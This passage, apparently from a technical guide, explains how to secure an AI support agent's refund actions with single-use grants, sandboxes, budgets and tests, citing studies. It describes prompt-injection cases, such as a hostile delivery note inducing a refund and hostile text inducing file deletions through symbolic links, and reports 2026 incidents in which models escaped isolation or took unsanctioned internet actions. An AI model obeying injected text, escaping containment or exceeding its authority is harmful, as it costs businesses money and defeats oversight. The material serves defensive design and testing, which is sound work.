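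An agent that is allowed to reach a destination can use whatever functions that destination makes available to it. Suppose the shop lets the runtime reach a workflow service so that the agent can order parcel labels. The same service is connected to the payment account because the finance team uses it for supplier refunds. If the service accepts the runtime's request to start the refund workflow, the customer gets her money without a grant, even though the runtime never contacts the payment company.

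For each allowed destination, the shop should find out:

- which effects the service can produce, and with whose authority
- whether it can forward a request to an address that the runtime can't reach
- whether it lets anyone store or publish data
- whether the runtime could use someone else's account there

The last two points matter, for example, when the shop allows a cloud storage service so that the agent can read product photos. A compromised runtime could log in at the same hostname with an attacker's account and upload customer records there.

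The model endpoint needs the same scrutiny, because an agent with a hosted model has to reach it and everything in the model's context goes to the provider. Podala Narasimha lists this as a remaining risk and reduces it by keeping secrets out of the context. On Google's platform, another control can limit where data flows even if the caller has valid credentials.

Some providers can also run web searches or code on their own servers as part of a model request. Those connections start from the provider's network, so the shop's egress rules don't cover them. If the agent doesn't need these features, the shop should switch them off in its account and have a component outside the runtime block requests that turn them on.

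### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox limits which files, devices, programs and network destinations a process can use. Its strength depends partly on how it separates the process from the host machine. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw can let code escape.

Podala Narasimha recommends stronger isolation for agent-written code. One option is gVisor, which handles the code's requests to the operating system in a separate layer, though this can slow down programs that make many such requests. Another is Kata Containers, which gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Google and Microsoft offer managed versions of these options, while operators on Amazon's service have to install and update the isolation software themselves.

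The architecture's sample sandbox has no credentials for the cluster, no administrator rights and, by default, no network access. Code running in it can write only to a temporary folder of limited size. Each session gets a new sandbox, so one user's session can't leave harmful files for the next.

The support agent could use such a sandbox to add up the refunds on a customer's orders. The runtime would supply the order data, and the script would return a total. Even if hostile text in an order had changed the script, the script could not send a refund, read a saved login or edit the payout file. It could still return a wrong total, so the issuer should calculate refund limits from the shop's records.

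A sandbox limits what code can reach, but it doesn't check whether a permitted call is wanted. Das gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email and sends the wrong one. If the runtime's sandbox allows a connection to the refund adapter, it will let through a request for either 120 or 1,200 euros. Only the grant check distinguishes between the two amounts. Even a call with a valid grant can be a misuse of the agent's authority, as the next section discusses.

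Two incidents in 2026 involved these different limits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations in July and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, and that they didn't have to escape their sandbox to do so because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

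Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the OpenAI case a containment failure and the AISI case an authority failure. In an authority failure, agents use access they already have to go beyond their task. Stronger isolation addresses containment failures. To prevent authority failures, an operator has to remove access that the task doesn't need and check the actions that remain possible. Both organisations were testing models with reduced safeguards, so the incidents don't indicate how often a customer support agent would behave this way.

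AISI now requires a justification before it gives agents internet access in an evaluation. The shop can apply the same rule by recording a reason, an owner and a review date for each destination it allows. If a task temporarily needs wider access, Podala Narasimha recommends sending the traffic through an inspecting proxy and asking a person to approve it. The shop should give that access to a separate sandbox and remove it when the task ends, so the runtime's own list stays the same.

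## What a valid grant still lets through

Suppose the shop has closed every alternate route, and a customer asks only when her lamp will arrive. While looking up the parcel, the agent reads a delivery note containing hostile text, and the model then proposes a refund of 120 euros on order 4471. The manager sees a real order, the correct amount and the original card, so she approves. The refund reaches the adapter with a valid grant, and the adapter pays it.

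The grant proves that the issuer approved this call. It doesn't prove that the customer wanted the refund or that the shop owed it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

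The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote to the file on the user's behalf. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it has authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and has no way to specify which one applies to a particular write.

Hardy considered having the compiler check the names of output files. But the directory had no name when the programmers wrote the code, some users might have legitimate access to it, and the compiler would need an update for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

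Hardy's solution is to use capabilities. The user gives the compiler a capability that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't give one to the compiler.

The single-use grant is a capability of this kind. But in Hardy's solution the user chooses the file, while in the shop the model proposes the refund and the issuer writes a grant for it. If hostile text influenced the proposal, the mistake happened before the issuer wrote the grant.

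### Leong's test of induced deletions

Leong measured this problem with agents that delete files. The sandbox had a real directory tree and a gate that required a token for every deletion. The runtime issued the token before it called the model and never showed it to the model. When the model proposed a deletion, the gate compared the path in the call with the folder the token covered. Leong compared the files before and after each trial, so the result didn't depend on the gate's log.

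The evaluation had 1,350 trials, divided equally among GPT-5.1, Claude-Sonnet-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. In 750 of them, the software rejected a forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned memory record before any model ran. The other 600 trials reached a model.

In 150 of those cases, a correctly signed record from a tool included a deletion request in its text, and the runtime held a token for one temporary folder. The signature showed only which component had supplied the text.

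| Where the hostile text directed the deletion | Trials | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the token's folder | 42 | 41 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
| Outside the folder | 36 | 31, of which 3 named no path | All refused |
| Outside, through a path containing `../` | 36 | 21 | All refused |
| Outside, through a link in the folder | 36 | 34 | All refused |

No trial removed a file outside a token's folder, and the gate refused all 83 attempts that named a path outside it. But the hostile text caused a deletion inside the folder in 31 of 42 trials (74%). The gate worked as designed, because the token permitted deletions there and the policy had no information about whether anyone wanted them.

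Leong's token is broader than the shop's grant because it covers a whole folder. If each grant covered one exact call, the runtime would have to ask the issuer about each file. This helps if the issuer has grounds to refuse, such as a list of the files the user named. But if the issuer's policy allows any deletion in the temporary folder, it will approve the induced deletions one at a time.

The gate also let wanted deletions through in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the failures came from a 500-token output limit that cut off Claude-Sonnet-5's calls. When Leong raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, wanted deletions rose to 144 of 150, but induced deletions also rose, from 31 to 36 of 42.

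The 34 attempts through a link show why a gate has to check the file that a call will actually affect. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another location. In this illustration, `shortcut` is a link to the project folder:

```
Written path:    /workspace/temp/shortcut/notes.txt
Resolved path:   /workspace/project/notes.txt
```

A check on the written path uses only the text. It simplifies the path, for example by working out `../` ("one folder up"), and then tests whether the result is in `/workspace/temp`. This catches attempts that use `../`, but the written path above passes. A check on the resolved path first follows the link and finds that the file is in the project folder.

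Leong ran both checks but enforced only the resolved-path check. It refused all 34 attempts, every one of which the written-path check would have allowed. Replaying the recorded calls showed that a gate relying on the written path would have allowed files outside the folder to be deleted in 28 of the 36 trials.

Someone could also change a link between the check and the deletion. Leong didn't test this, so an adapter for file operations needs its own protection against it.

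The evaluation is a functional test. The gate follows fixed rules, so the absence of deletions outside the folder confirms that the code applied those rules correctly to these inputs. The 150 trials used only 16 hostile texts, so they don't show how well the gate would withstand an attacker who adapts. The result also covers only deletions, and the tool for listing files passed the model's path to the operating system without checking that it was inside the folder. Leong released no code, prompts or logs with the paper, and no one else has replicated the results.

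### Approved commands with wider effects

Even a call that the user wants can do more than its text suggests. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested this in Claude Code with harmless tasks and no hostile text. (This is Yang Wang of Fudan University, not the Wang who wrote about ZeroGate.)

In one scenario, the developer approves the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`. Git records a project's history, and this command saves the changes the developer has selected. But the project contains a script that Git runs before every commit and that selects every changed file. The commit therefore includes a file of scratch notes that wasn't mentioned in the approval.

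This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%). In eight of the nine, Claude Code ran exactly the approved command, and in the ninth the model added a harmless status command. In ten of the other runs, the model tried a commit with a narrower effect than the approved one, such as a commit limited to a single file, and Claude Code refused it because its text didn't match the approval.

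Wang tested six classes of mismatch, one of them in two ways, with 19 or 20 valid runs for each test. He also designed a token that ties an approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. To evaluate it, he replayed the recorded calls from 118 runs and counted how many mismatches would still have occurred:

| Class | What happened | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|---|
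| Scope | An approved test command read a file that its text didn't name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Arguments | An approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Session | A stored approval worked in a new session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agent | A subagent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool | The shell contacted a server when only the web tool had approval | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
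| Tool | The command `cat` started a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Description | The text for the approval screen omitted the affected file | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token contains the agent and session identifiers, which prevented another agent or session from using it. It blocked every such attempt in six additional live runs. However, Wang simulated the earlier session with an invented identifier, so the test didn't cover a real approval carried between sessions. None of the six live sessions completed its task after the block, and Wang didn't test whether the token could allow a legitimate handoff.

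The token had no effect on the scope class. In the arguments class, it stopped only one run, the one with the added status command, and this reduction is not statistically significant.

Both results follow from where the check takes place:

```
Claude Code
  └─ shell: git commit -m "wip"       <- the check sees this call
       └─ git
            └─ project script: selects every changed file
```

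The check runs before the shell starts and receives only the call's tool, arguments, agent and session. Suppose two copies of a project are identical except that one contains a script that adds notes to the commit. If the same agent makes the same commit call in both copies under the same session, the check must give the same answer, even though only one commit will include the notes. Stricter matching or an argument digest can't separate the two cases because none of the fields differ.

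The test with `cat`, a command that normally displays a file, shows that a model can miss such an effect too. In one run, the model used `cat` to read a file, and a planted program with that name wrote to the file. The model then declined to write to the same file because it had permission only to read.

One possible defence is to compare the machine's state at approval with its state at execution. This would reveal a script installed in between, but not Wang's scripts, which were there before the approval. Catching those would require predicting what the installed scripts will do, which Wang leaves as an open problem.

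A narrower tool is usually easier to build. A commit adapter could accept a list of files, switch off the project's scripts and compare the selected files with the list before it commits. The shop should look for similar effects behind `refund_create`. For example, if the payment account sends a 20-euro voucher with every refund, a grant for 120 euros gives the customer 140 euros in value. The shop can turn that rule off or show the voucher on the approval page.

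Wang's percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary projects, because he planted the scripts himself. They also depend on his own rule for what an approval covers, and a developer who installed such a script may well want its effect. The runs used one version of Claude Code with one model, and each run began with a summary of an earlier session, so they were not fully independent. The paper is a working draft that Wang had not yet submitted for review. His prototype stores the token's key in a file that the agent's user account can read.

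### Ten refunds and a limit of 500 euros

Grants cover individual calls, so they don't limit the combined effect of several calls. Suppose hostile text leads the agent to propose ten refunds of 120 euros on ten different orders. The manager sees them over a day and finds nothing wrong with any of them. The adapter receives ten valid grants and pays 1,200 euros, although the shop never meant the agent to refund more than 500 euros a day.

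A cumulative budget stops this. Before each refund, the adapter adds the new amount to the day's total and refuses the call if the result exceeds 500 euros:

| Refund | Day's total if the adapter pays | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 120 euros | Pay |
| Second | 240 euros | Pay |
| Third | 360 euros | Pay |
| Fourth | 480 euros | Pay |
| Fifth | 600 euros | Refuse |

The other five refunds fail for the same reason. The shop loses at most 480 euros to these calls instead of 1,200, though a later refund of 20 euros or less could still go through. The adapter has to charge the budget in the same transaction that consumes the nonce. If the issuer only checked the total when issuing each grant, it could issue all ten before the adapter had paid any refunds.

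The shop also has to decide which refunds count toward the limit. With a limit of 500 euros for each customer, an attacker with ten accounts could get 480 euros through each, or 4,800 euros in total. A limit for the whole agent prevents that, but four unwanted refunds in the morning would then block honest customers for the rest of the day. The shop can use both limits and let a manager raise the agent's limit after reviewing the earlier refunds.

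A limit that resets at midnight leaves another gap. The agent could refund 480 euros at 23:55 and another 480 at 00:05, for a total of 960 euros in ten minutes. Counting refunds over the last 24 hours instead of the calendar day closes this gap.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate with budgets of this kind. An operator can authorise a type of call in advance, with a maximum amount per call, a cumulative maximum, an expiry and a limit on the number of uses. The advance authorisation doesn't cover a call whose amount the gate can't determine. The gate charges the budget when it permits a call, before the tool runs, so a payment that later fails still uses up part of the budget.

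AGATE also records the target of each call, such as a file or a web address. When a protected call affects the same target again, the gate requires another approval, even if the call's contents have changed. This can catch repeated actions that have no amount to add up.

A total doesn't help when the harm comes from a combination of different actions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent reads a value from a local file and enters it in a DNS record, as its maintenance instructions require. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it. To stop this, a gate needs a record of where the value came from.

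### Proposed replies

Researchers have proposed several checks that use more information than the fields of a call. Each one addresses a different failure:

| What goes wrong | Proposed reply | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text leads to a permitted action that nobody requested | Intent certificate | It limits the agent to what the user's own message asks for |
| The action fits the request, but an amount or recipient is wrong | Task-scoped authorisation | Each service works out the arguments that the task implies |
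| Private or untrusted data ends up in an outgoing call | Provenance check | The gate tracks where the data came from |
| Hostile text adds or changes steps in the agent's plan | Control-flow separation | Untrusted data cannot alter the program that the agent runs |

### Intent certificates

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a gateway that turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action and the records, amounts and effects they may involve. The gateway hides tools that don't fit the certificate and checks every proposed call against it. The gateway derives the certificate only from the authenticated message, so attachments, web pages, tool results and stored memory can't add anything to it.

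In the shop, the question "When will my lamp arrive?" would produce a certificate for looking up orders. The hostile delivery note could still lead the model to propose a refund, but the gateway would block that proposal. Leong's induced deletions are the same kind of failure, so an accurate certificate should prevent them too.

Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one she picks, the first certificate permits only finding and displaying the duplicates. The gateway issues a second certificate for the deletion after she picks one.

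Zhu and Wang tested the gateway in 306 complete runs with language models on synthetic tasks, and no unsafe action took effect. However, the gateway accepted unsafe authority in 9% to 27% of the measured cases, depending on the run, and all of these cases ended as drafts awaiting review. A stricter method removed the unsafe drafts but made the agent considerably less useful.

The remaining weakness is the step from message to certificate. Software has to interpret the message, and a certificate that is too broad can permit unwanted actions within the agent's ordinary permissions. Reviewing drafts also takes time, and an attacker could flood reviewers with plausible ones. Both authors list the company Accentrust as an affiliation, and the tests used their own prototype.

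A certificate also doesn't protect the shop from a dishonest customer. If she falsely claims the lamp arrived broken, the refund is still exactly what she asked for. The shop has to address this through its refund policy, for example by requiring a photo or waiting for the returned lamp.

### Task-scoped authorisation

A payment can be within an agent's spending limit and still not be what the user wanted. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that may spend up to 500 dollars and is told to pay 100. The limit would still allow a payment of 499. Their system, PAuth, is meant to authorise only the exact calls that the task requires.

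Each service involved receives the user's task and uses a language model to translate it into a formula for the call that service should receive. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase works out that the amount must be the Citi balance divided by four. Citi reports a balance of $400 in a signed message that also records how it produced the value. Chase then accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to another recipient.

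For order 4471, the task might be "refund the price of the broken lamp to the card I used". The order service would sign the price and the card identifier, and the refund adapter would check that the call contains those values.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 hostile calls that changed values, substituted tools or skipped conditions. It accepted all the ordinary tasks and blocked all the hostile calls. It can also spare users many approval prompts, since 44 of the tasks needed at least three tool calls.

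These results require every service, including an outside payment company, to support the signed messages and have a language model that translates tasks correctly. The user must also review each task carefully before submitting it and word it unambiguously. An ambiguous request such as "Give me something back for the lamp" would need clarification first. Unrecognised calls trigger a question to the user, so most translation errors should cause extra prompts instead of unauthorised payments.

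### Provenance checks

Provenance checks address cases like the credential in the DNS record. AGATE records pieces of text from files, web pages and tool results, along with their sources. When a call would send data to a protected destination, the gate looks for those pieces in the call's arguments, even if the agent has permission to use the tool.

The check works best when the agent copies text unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting a parameter could get past it. The check also caused refusals in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because ordinary work often involves copying text. A shop whose agent quotes order details in customer emails would probably see such refusals too.

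*PACE*, which also describes the one-use token discussed earlier, combines two checks before each call. The first looks for a path by which private or untrusted data could lead to a harmful effect and tries to cut it. The second compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the authenticated user request. It can check, for example, the resource, the arguments, the budget and how far the agent has delegated the task.

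The evaluation of PACE covered eight benchmarks and three models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. In the worst group of attacks on AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate from 100% to 8.1% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 99.8% to 5.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a small test with attacks that adapted to the defence, none of 30 succeeded against PACE, compared with 21 of 30 without it.

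In a separate test of the components, the data check sharply reduced useful work when used by itself. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks with a Qwen model and no defence, attacks succeeded in 37.4% of cases and the agent scored 76.8% for useful work. Either check alone reduced attack success to zero, but useful work fell to 13.6% with the data check and only to 64.6% with the permission check. The full system scored 67.2% for useful work.

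With PACE, useful work fell by at most about three percentage points on full benchmarks, but it dropped from 66.7% to 33.3% on a sample from the AgentDyn benchmark, so an operator should measure the loss on its own tasks. To limit this loss, the version that produced these results can allow a call that the data check blocked if the permission check accepts it. The guarantee about data paths doesn't hold for such calls. PACE's text matching also doesn't cover paraphrased, translated or split data.

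### Control-flow separation

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025. According to Leong, it separates control flow (the steps a program takes) from the data those steps process. Untrusted data can't change the program the agent runs, and the system enforces policies on each tool call.

For the lamp question, the program might look up order 4471, read the delivery note and report the date. Text in the note could make the reported date wrong but couldn't add a refund to the program. If the program does include a refund, control-flow separation doesn't ensure the amount is right. CaMeL therefore also tracks where data came from and, as Wang notes, asks the user to confirm calls that violate its policy.

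Sharma and colleagues treat CaMeL as complementary to PAuth because CaMeL applies general rules about where data may go, whereas PAuth determines what one user requested in one task. A rule that lets data from the shop's records reach the payment service doesn't check whether this customer asked for a refund.

The available comparison suggests that CaMeL can substantially reduce how much useful work an agent completes. *PACE* reports that on AgentDojo, the score for useful work fell with CaMeL from 73.8% to 57.0% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 62.6% to 35.1% for Qwen-3.8-27B. In the worst group of attacks, 36.1% still succeeded against gpt-5.6-luna but only 0.3% against Qwen-3.8-27B. On AgentDyn, useful work fell to between zero and 3.8% across the three models. *PACE* presents a competing system, and CaMeL's own developers might have configured CaMeL differently.

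### Adding these checks to the refund design

The shop can start with the cumulative budget, which needs no language model and uses the database that the adapter already has. Next, the issuer can require the customer to have asked for a refund in an authenticated message before it considers a proposal. This simple version of an intent certificate would have stopped the refund that the delivery note induced. The issuer should read the message from the shop's chat system, not from the runtime.

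Provenance checks are more useful for agents that handle confidential files or send data to outside services. None of these checks can reliably detect when a tool has an extra effect. PACE's guarantees don't cover hidden secondary calls, and Zhu and Wang assume that each adapter correctly declares its effects.

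## Testing whether a gate is binding

Before its deployment goes live, the shop has to try to complete a refund without a grant and check whether any money moved. A log of refused calls isn't enough to decide whether to accept the deployment, because an advisory gate can produce the same log.

### The removal test

The tester applies the removal test to a running system by stopping the gate and checking that every protected effect stops too. The shop's gate has several parts, so the tester removes them one at a time. The test customer should have a card that belongs to the shop and orders created for the test, with amounts of one or two euros.

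1. Leave everything running and make a refund with a valid grant. Confirm that it appears in the payment company's records. Without this step, a later refund might fail only because the test order is faulty.
2. Stop the issuer and wait for existing grants to expire. Try a refund through the runtime.
3. Restart the issuer and stop the refund adapter. Try again, including a request straight to the payment company with any credentials the runtime holds. Leave the adapter stopped until every scheduled job has run, because the nightly returns job could pay the refund hours later.
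4. Restart the adapter and remove the runtime's own hook. The adapter must still refuse a call without a grant.

No refund should reach the card after step 1. The tester then repeats the steps for store credit and bank transfers. The manager's emergency procedure will still work, as intended, so the tester should also confirm that the runtime can't log in to it.

Test requests have to come from the runtime's own account, because a test from an administrator's laptop could fail where the runtime would succeed, or the reverse. In the ZeroGate paper, Wang recommends calling the destination directly with the agent's actual credentials, then stopping the gate and checking that no other worker can carry out the operation.

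The gate must also be in enforcing mode. Many deployments start in shadow mode, in which the gate records its decisions but lets every call through. Wang points out that shadow mode can reveal missing adapters but can't show that the gate prevented anything.

Stopping the gate in production interrupts real refunds. Testing on a separate copy of the system avoids this, but the copy's keys and network rules may differ from those in production. The shop can run the full test on the copy and repeat the direct call in production.

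### Tests of the adapter

The next tests check whether the adapter accepts only the right grant. The last column gives the number of refunds the tester should find at the payment company.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected response | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid grant | Sends the approved call | The adapter accepts it | 1 |
| No grant | Sends the call alone | The adapter refuses | 0 |
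| Expired grant | Sends the grant two minutes after issue | The adapter refuses | 0 |
| Changed argument | Sends a grant for 1.00 with a call for 2.00 | The adapter refuses and the grant stays unused | 0 |
| Second use | Sends the same grant and call twice | The adapter accepts only the first | 1 |
| Two simultaneous uses | Sends the same grant to two workers at once | Only one worker accepts it | 1 |
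| Wrong adapter | Sends the grant to a second refund adapter | The second adapter refuses | 0 |
| Old policy version | Raises the version after issue, then sends the grant within its minute | The adapter refuses | 0 |
| Issuer offline | Proposes a refund while the issuer is stopped | The runtime gets no grant | 0 |
| Nonce store offline | Sends a valid grant while the database is unreachable | The adapter refuses | 0 |

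Each test should contain only one fault. If the grant in the changed-argument test has also expired, the adapter may refuse it for that reason, and the tester won't learn whether the digest check works. The reason for each refusal therefore matters. Das's pseudocode returns `ARGS_SUBSTITUTION` for a changed argument and `SINK_MISMATCH` for the wrong adapter, but it uses `STALE_OR_USED` for both expired and used grants. The shop should give those two cases separate codes.

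*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a similar set of tests for a gateway that checks signed grants. He and Yu, who work at OpenKedge.io, separately counted issued grants, consumed grants, requests received by the target and completed changes. When the tester altered the parameters or the target after approval, the gateway refused the call without consuming the grant. When 32 calls presented one grant at the same time, the target recorded one change and the gateway refused the other 31. All tests ran on one computer against a simulated target, so the results don't cover a real payment service.

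Skipping one of these tests can leave a serious fault undetected. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026), a study of runtimes for stateful agents, removed one safeguard at a time and ran 120 cases for each. It reports 12 unsafe effects without the check that ties a permission to the exact attempt, and another 12 without the rule that each permission can be used only once. A changed-argument test and a second-use test check for these two kinds of fault, respectively.

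For the old-policy test, the shop should change the policy where its staff normally edit it. Writing the new version straight into the adapter's database would skip the update path, which can also fail. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes a test with two policy engines, one for files and one for a database. Once both had received a rule denying the calls, they refused all 225 calls. When the file engine's update path was cut, the engine still applied the old rule and allowed all 112 of its calls, all of which took effect.

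The shop's adapter has the same weakness. The shop can make it refuse refunds when it has had no contact with the policy source for a set time, and test that rule. If the shop doesn't do this, it should state in the acceptance record that a withdrawn permission may keep working while updates fail.

The offline tests should cover every component the gate depends on. Muruaga's gateway also denies an action if it can't reach the audit evidence store, so a test of that design would disconnect this store as well. Wang adds full queues, crashes and wrong clocks to the list, and recommends agreeing in advance on how quickly the system must refuse.

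### Testing each route

The system's owner tests every route in the inventory with the same test accounts, and confirms for each one that the refund can't be completed. For the shop, this means verifying the following:

| Route | What the tester verifies |
|---|---|
| Direct request from the runtime | The payment company records no refund |
| Generated code in the sandbox | The code finds no login and can't reach the payment company |
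| Browser | The payment page doesn't open and no saved session works |
| Nightly returns job | A test order marked "returned" stays unpaid until the job has a grant |
| Payout file | The runtime's account can't add a line |
| Finance agent | Its refund for the support agent needs a grant |
| Store-credit tool | No voucher appears without a grant |

Where two barriers protect a route, the tester should check each one separately. If the network blocks the direct request, the test doesn't show whether the runtime still holds a working payment key. If it does, a later change to the network rules could make that key usable. The owner can check for the key in the credential inventory and with the payment company.

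A script should make these requests, not a model, because an agent may decline to bypass the gate even when the route is open. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* also reports 20 tests with live agents while a policy update was missing. The agent made later calls in 18 runs, and those calls changed something in 16. The other four of the 20 runs produced no change, even though the update was missing in those too.

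This procedure can test only the routes in the inventory. Wang (2026) warns in *Matoi*, a study of when earlier approvals can be reused, that an inventory falsely marked complete invalidates a claim of full coverage. A second person should therefore rebuild the inventory from the payment company's records before the shop accepts the result.

### Reading the result at the target

The tester needs to know what happened to the money, and the adapter's log records only decisions. A faulty adapter can log "denied" and still send the request, which Das's draft explicitly forbids.

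In one of He and Yu's tests, the simulated target made the change and then returned an error. The gateway could only record the outcome as unknown, while the target's record showed one completed change. *From Evidence to Effect* found a similar gap in its test without single consumption. The completion flag was set in all 60 cases where the action was allowed, but only 48 had the right number of effects.

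The tester should therefore look up the test order in the payment company's own records, using a login that the runtime and the adapter don't have. The record must belong to the final system in the chain. When Wang tested altered and expired passes, the experimental service reported no record of the file. Wang notes that this response isn't a direct check of the Azure storage behind the service.

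A test has not passed while a refund is still pending, so the tester should leave the test open until the payment company could no longer process a delayed request. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly counts an effect as committed only when there is a matching receipt from the system that carried it out, and classifies missing evidence as indeterminate.

### Reconciling 1,000 refunds with 997 grants

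Once the gate is running, the shop can compare all refunds with all consumed grants. The adapter already sends the grant's nonce to the payment company as an idempotency key. If the company's records don't display that key, the adapter should also put the nonce in a reference field. A refund matches a grant only if the nonce, order, amount and card agree, and each grant can match only one refund.

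Suppose the payment company lists 1,000 refunds for September and the adapter's database lists 997 consumed grants. The totals differ by three, but matching the entries one by one gives a different picture:

| Refunds at the payment company | Number |
|---|---|
| Match one consumed grant | 994 |
| Match a recorded emergency refund | 2 |
| Repeat a nonce that already has a refund | 1 |
| Came from the accounting plug-in's key | 2 |
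| Have no explanation | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,000** |

| Consumed grants | Number |
|---|---|
| Match one refund | 994 |
| Payment company rejected the request | 1 |
| Adapter crashed before sending | 1 |
| Request timed out and the outcome is unknown | 1 |
| **Total** | **997** |

Six refunds have no grant of their own, and three grants have no refund. If the shop had compared only the totals, it would have looked for three refunds instead of six. With three more unused grants, the totals would have been equal and the shop might not have looked at all.

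The two emergency refunds are legitimate if the manager's records support them. The repeated nonce suggests a retry paid the same refund twice, so the shop should examine the idempotency key and the recovery procedure. The plug-in's refunds came through a route the shop knew about and had accepted until December.

The unexplained refund matters most, because it is direct evidence of an alternate route if the grant records are complete. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) cautions that a missing record of a check does not by itself prove a bypass. The shop should first rule out a restored backup or a deleted entry. If the records are intact, the payment company's log should show which key or login was used to make the refund.

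The grant with an unknown outcome has to be checked with the payment company. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorising delegated actions, treats such an effect as unresolved until the provider reports a final result or accepted evidence shows that nothing happened.

The comparison should cover the same period on both sides, with a margin for refunds around midnight. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out an open route that nobody has used yet.

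### Das's four operator measures

Das suggests that operators treat the draft's design as live when four statements hold in their production logs. A log can establish some of them better than others:

| Measure | What the adapter's log can establish | What else the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every high-risk tool call has a consumed grant | This holds for calls through the adapter | Reconciliation with the payment company |
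| A changed argument leads to a denial, not to a retry that skips the check | The adapter denied the call | The payment company's records, to rule out a payment by another path |
| A call delegated too many times never reaches the tool | This holds if the recorded number of handoffs is right | A test with too many handoffs, and a count that doesn't come from the runtime |
| No second path can complete the same effect without the same checks | Nothing | The removal test and the route tests |

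The second and third measures can also look perfect because the situations they measure never arose. If no call in September had a changed argument, the log doesn't show how the adapter would have handled one. The shop can create these situations with its test accounts.

### What zero failures show

A supplier may report that none of 83 attacks succeeded. To work out what that could mean, suppose that each attack has the same probability *p* of getting through and that the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

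```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 83 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,360 | 0.22% |

With 83 trials, a gate that fails 3.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing every one. Even a 1% failure rate would be serious for the shop, because an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about ten times.

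The bound is valid only if the trials are independent, and trials of agents often aren't. Suppose a supplier runs ten prompts 30 times each, for 300 trials, and each prompt always gives the same result. The supplier then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%, not 1.0%. Trials on the same model are also related. In Leong's study of deletion prompts, the uncertainty interval for one average became 4.5 times wider when the calculation treated each model's trials as a group.

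The ZeroGate test that produced no false acceptances used 1,360 inputs, but they came from only 68 of Wang's scenarios. Counting each scenario as one trial raises the upper bound on the false acceptance rate from 0.22% to 4.3%. Even that bound is valid for real attacks only if the scenarios were a random sample of them, which Wang doesn't claim.

An adaptive attacker also breaks the assumption, because each attempt depends on the earlier refusals. The success rate can rise as the attacker learns, so past failures don't put an upper limit on it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* therefore treats ScopeGate's 29 refusals in such a test as evidence about that attacker and that number of attempts, not as a general proof.

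Repeating the same test of a fixed rule, such as a digest comparison, adds almost no evidence. If the adapter refuses a refund of 1,200 euros once, it will refuse the identical call 300 times under the same conditions. Flaws are more likely in cases that nobody tried, such as the "NaN" amount that ScopeGate's early prototype accepted. The same caution applies to the 83 out-of-folder deletions that Leong's gate refused.

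*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) shows that repeating attacks can miss a failure that varying the test conditions reveals. The system refused all 500 repeated attacks, but one of 15 distinct test conditions got through. In that condition, a delegated task had gained permission to approve a reimbursement, and the component under test missed the change because it checked only the sequence of participants and the destination. The test examined this component in isolation, so it doesn't show that an outside attacker could have bypassed the whole system.

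The shop should therefore change every field in the grant, one at a time, and also try leaving it out. It should also test unusual amounts, such as zero, negative numbers and text, and repeat all the tests for each adapter.

Tests of simultaneous requests are an exception and are worth repeating, because the timing varies. In tests by He and Yu, 6,560 attempts to claim 82 single-use permissions produced exactly one successful claim per permission. All attempts on one permission belong to the same race, so the sample is at most 82 races, which gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the failure rate.

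### Accepting the deployment and testing it again

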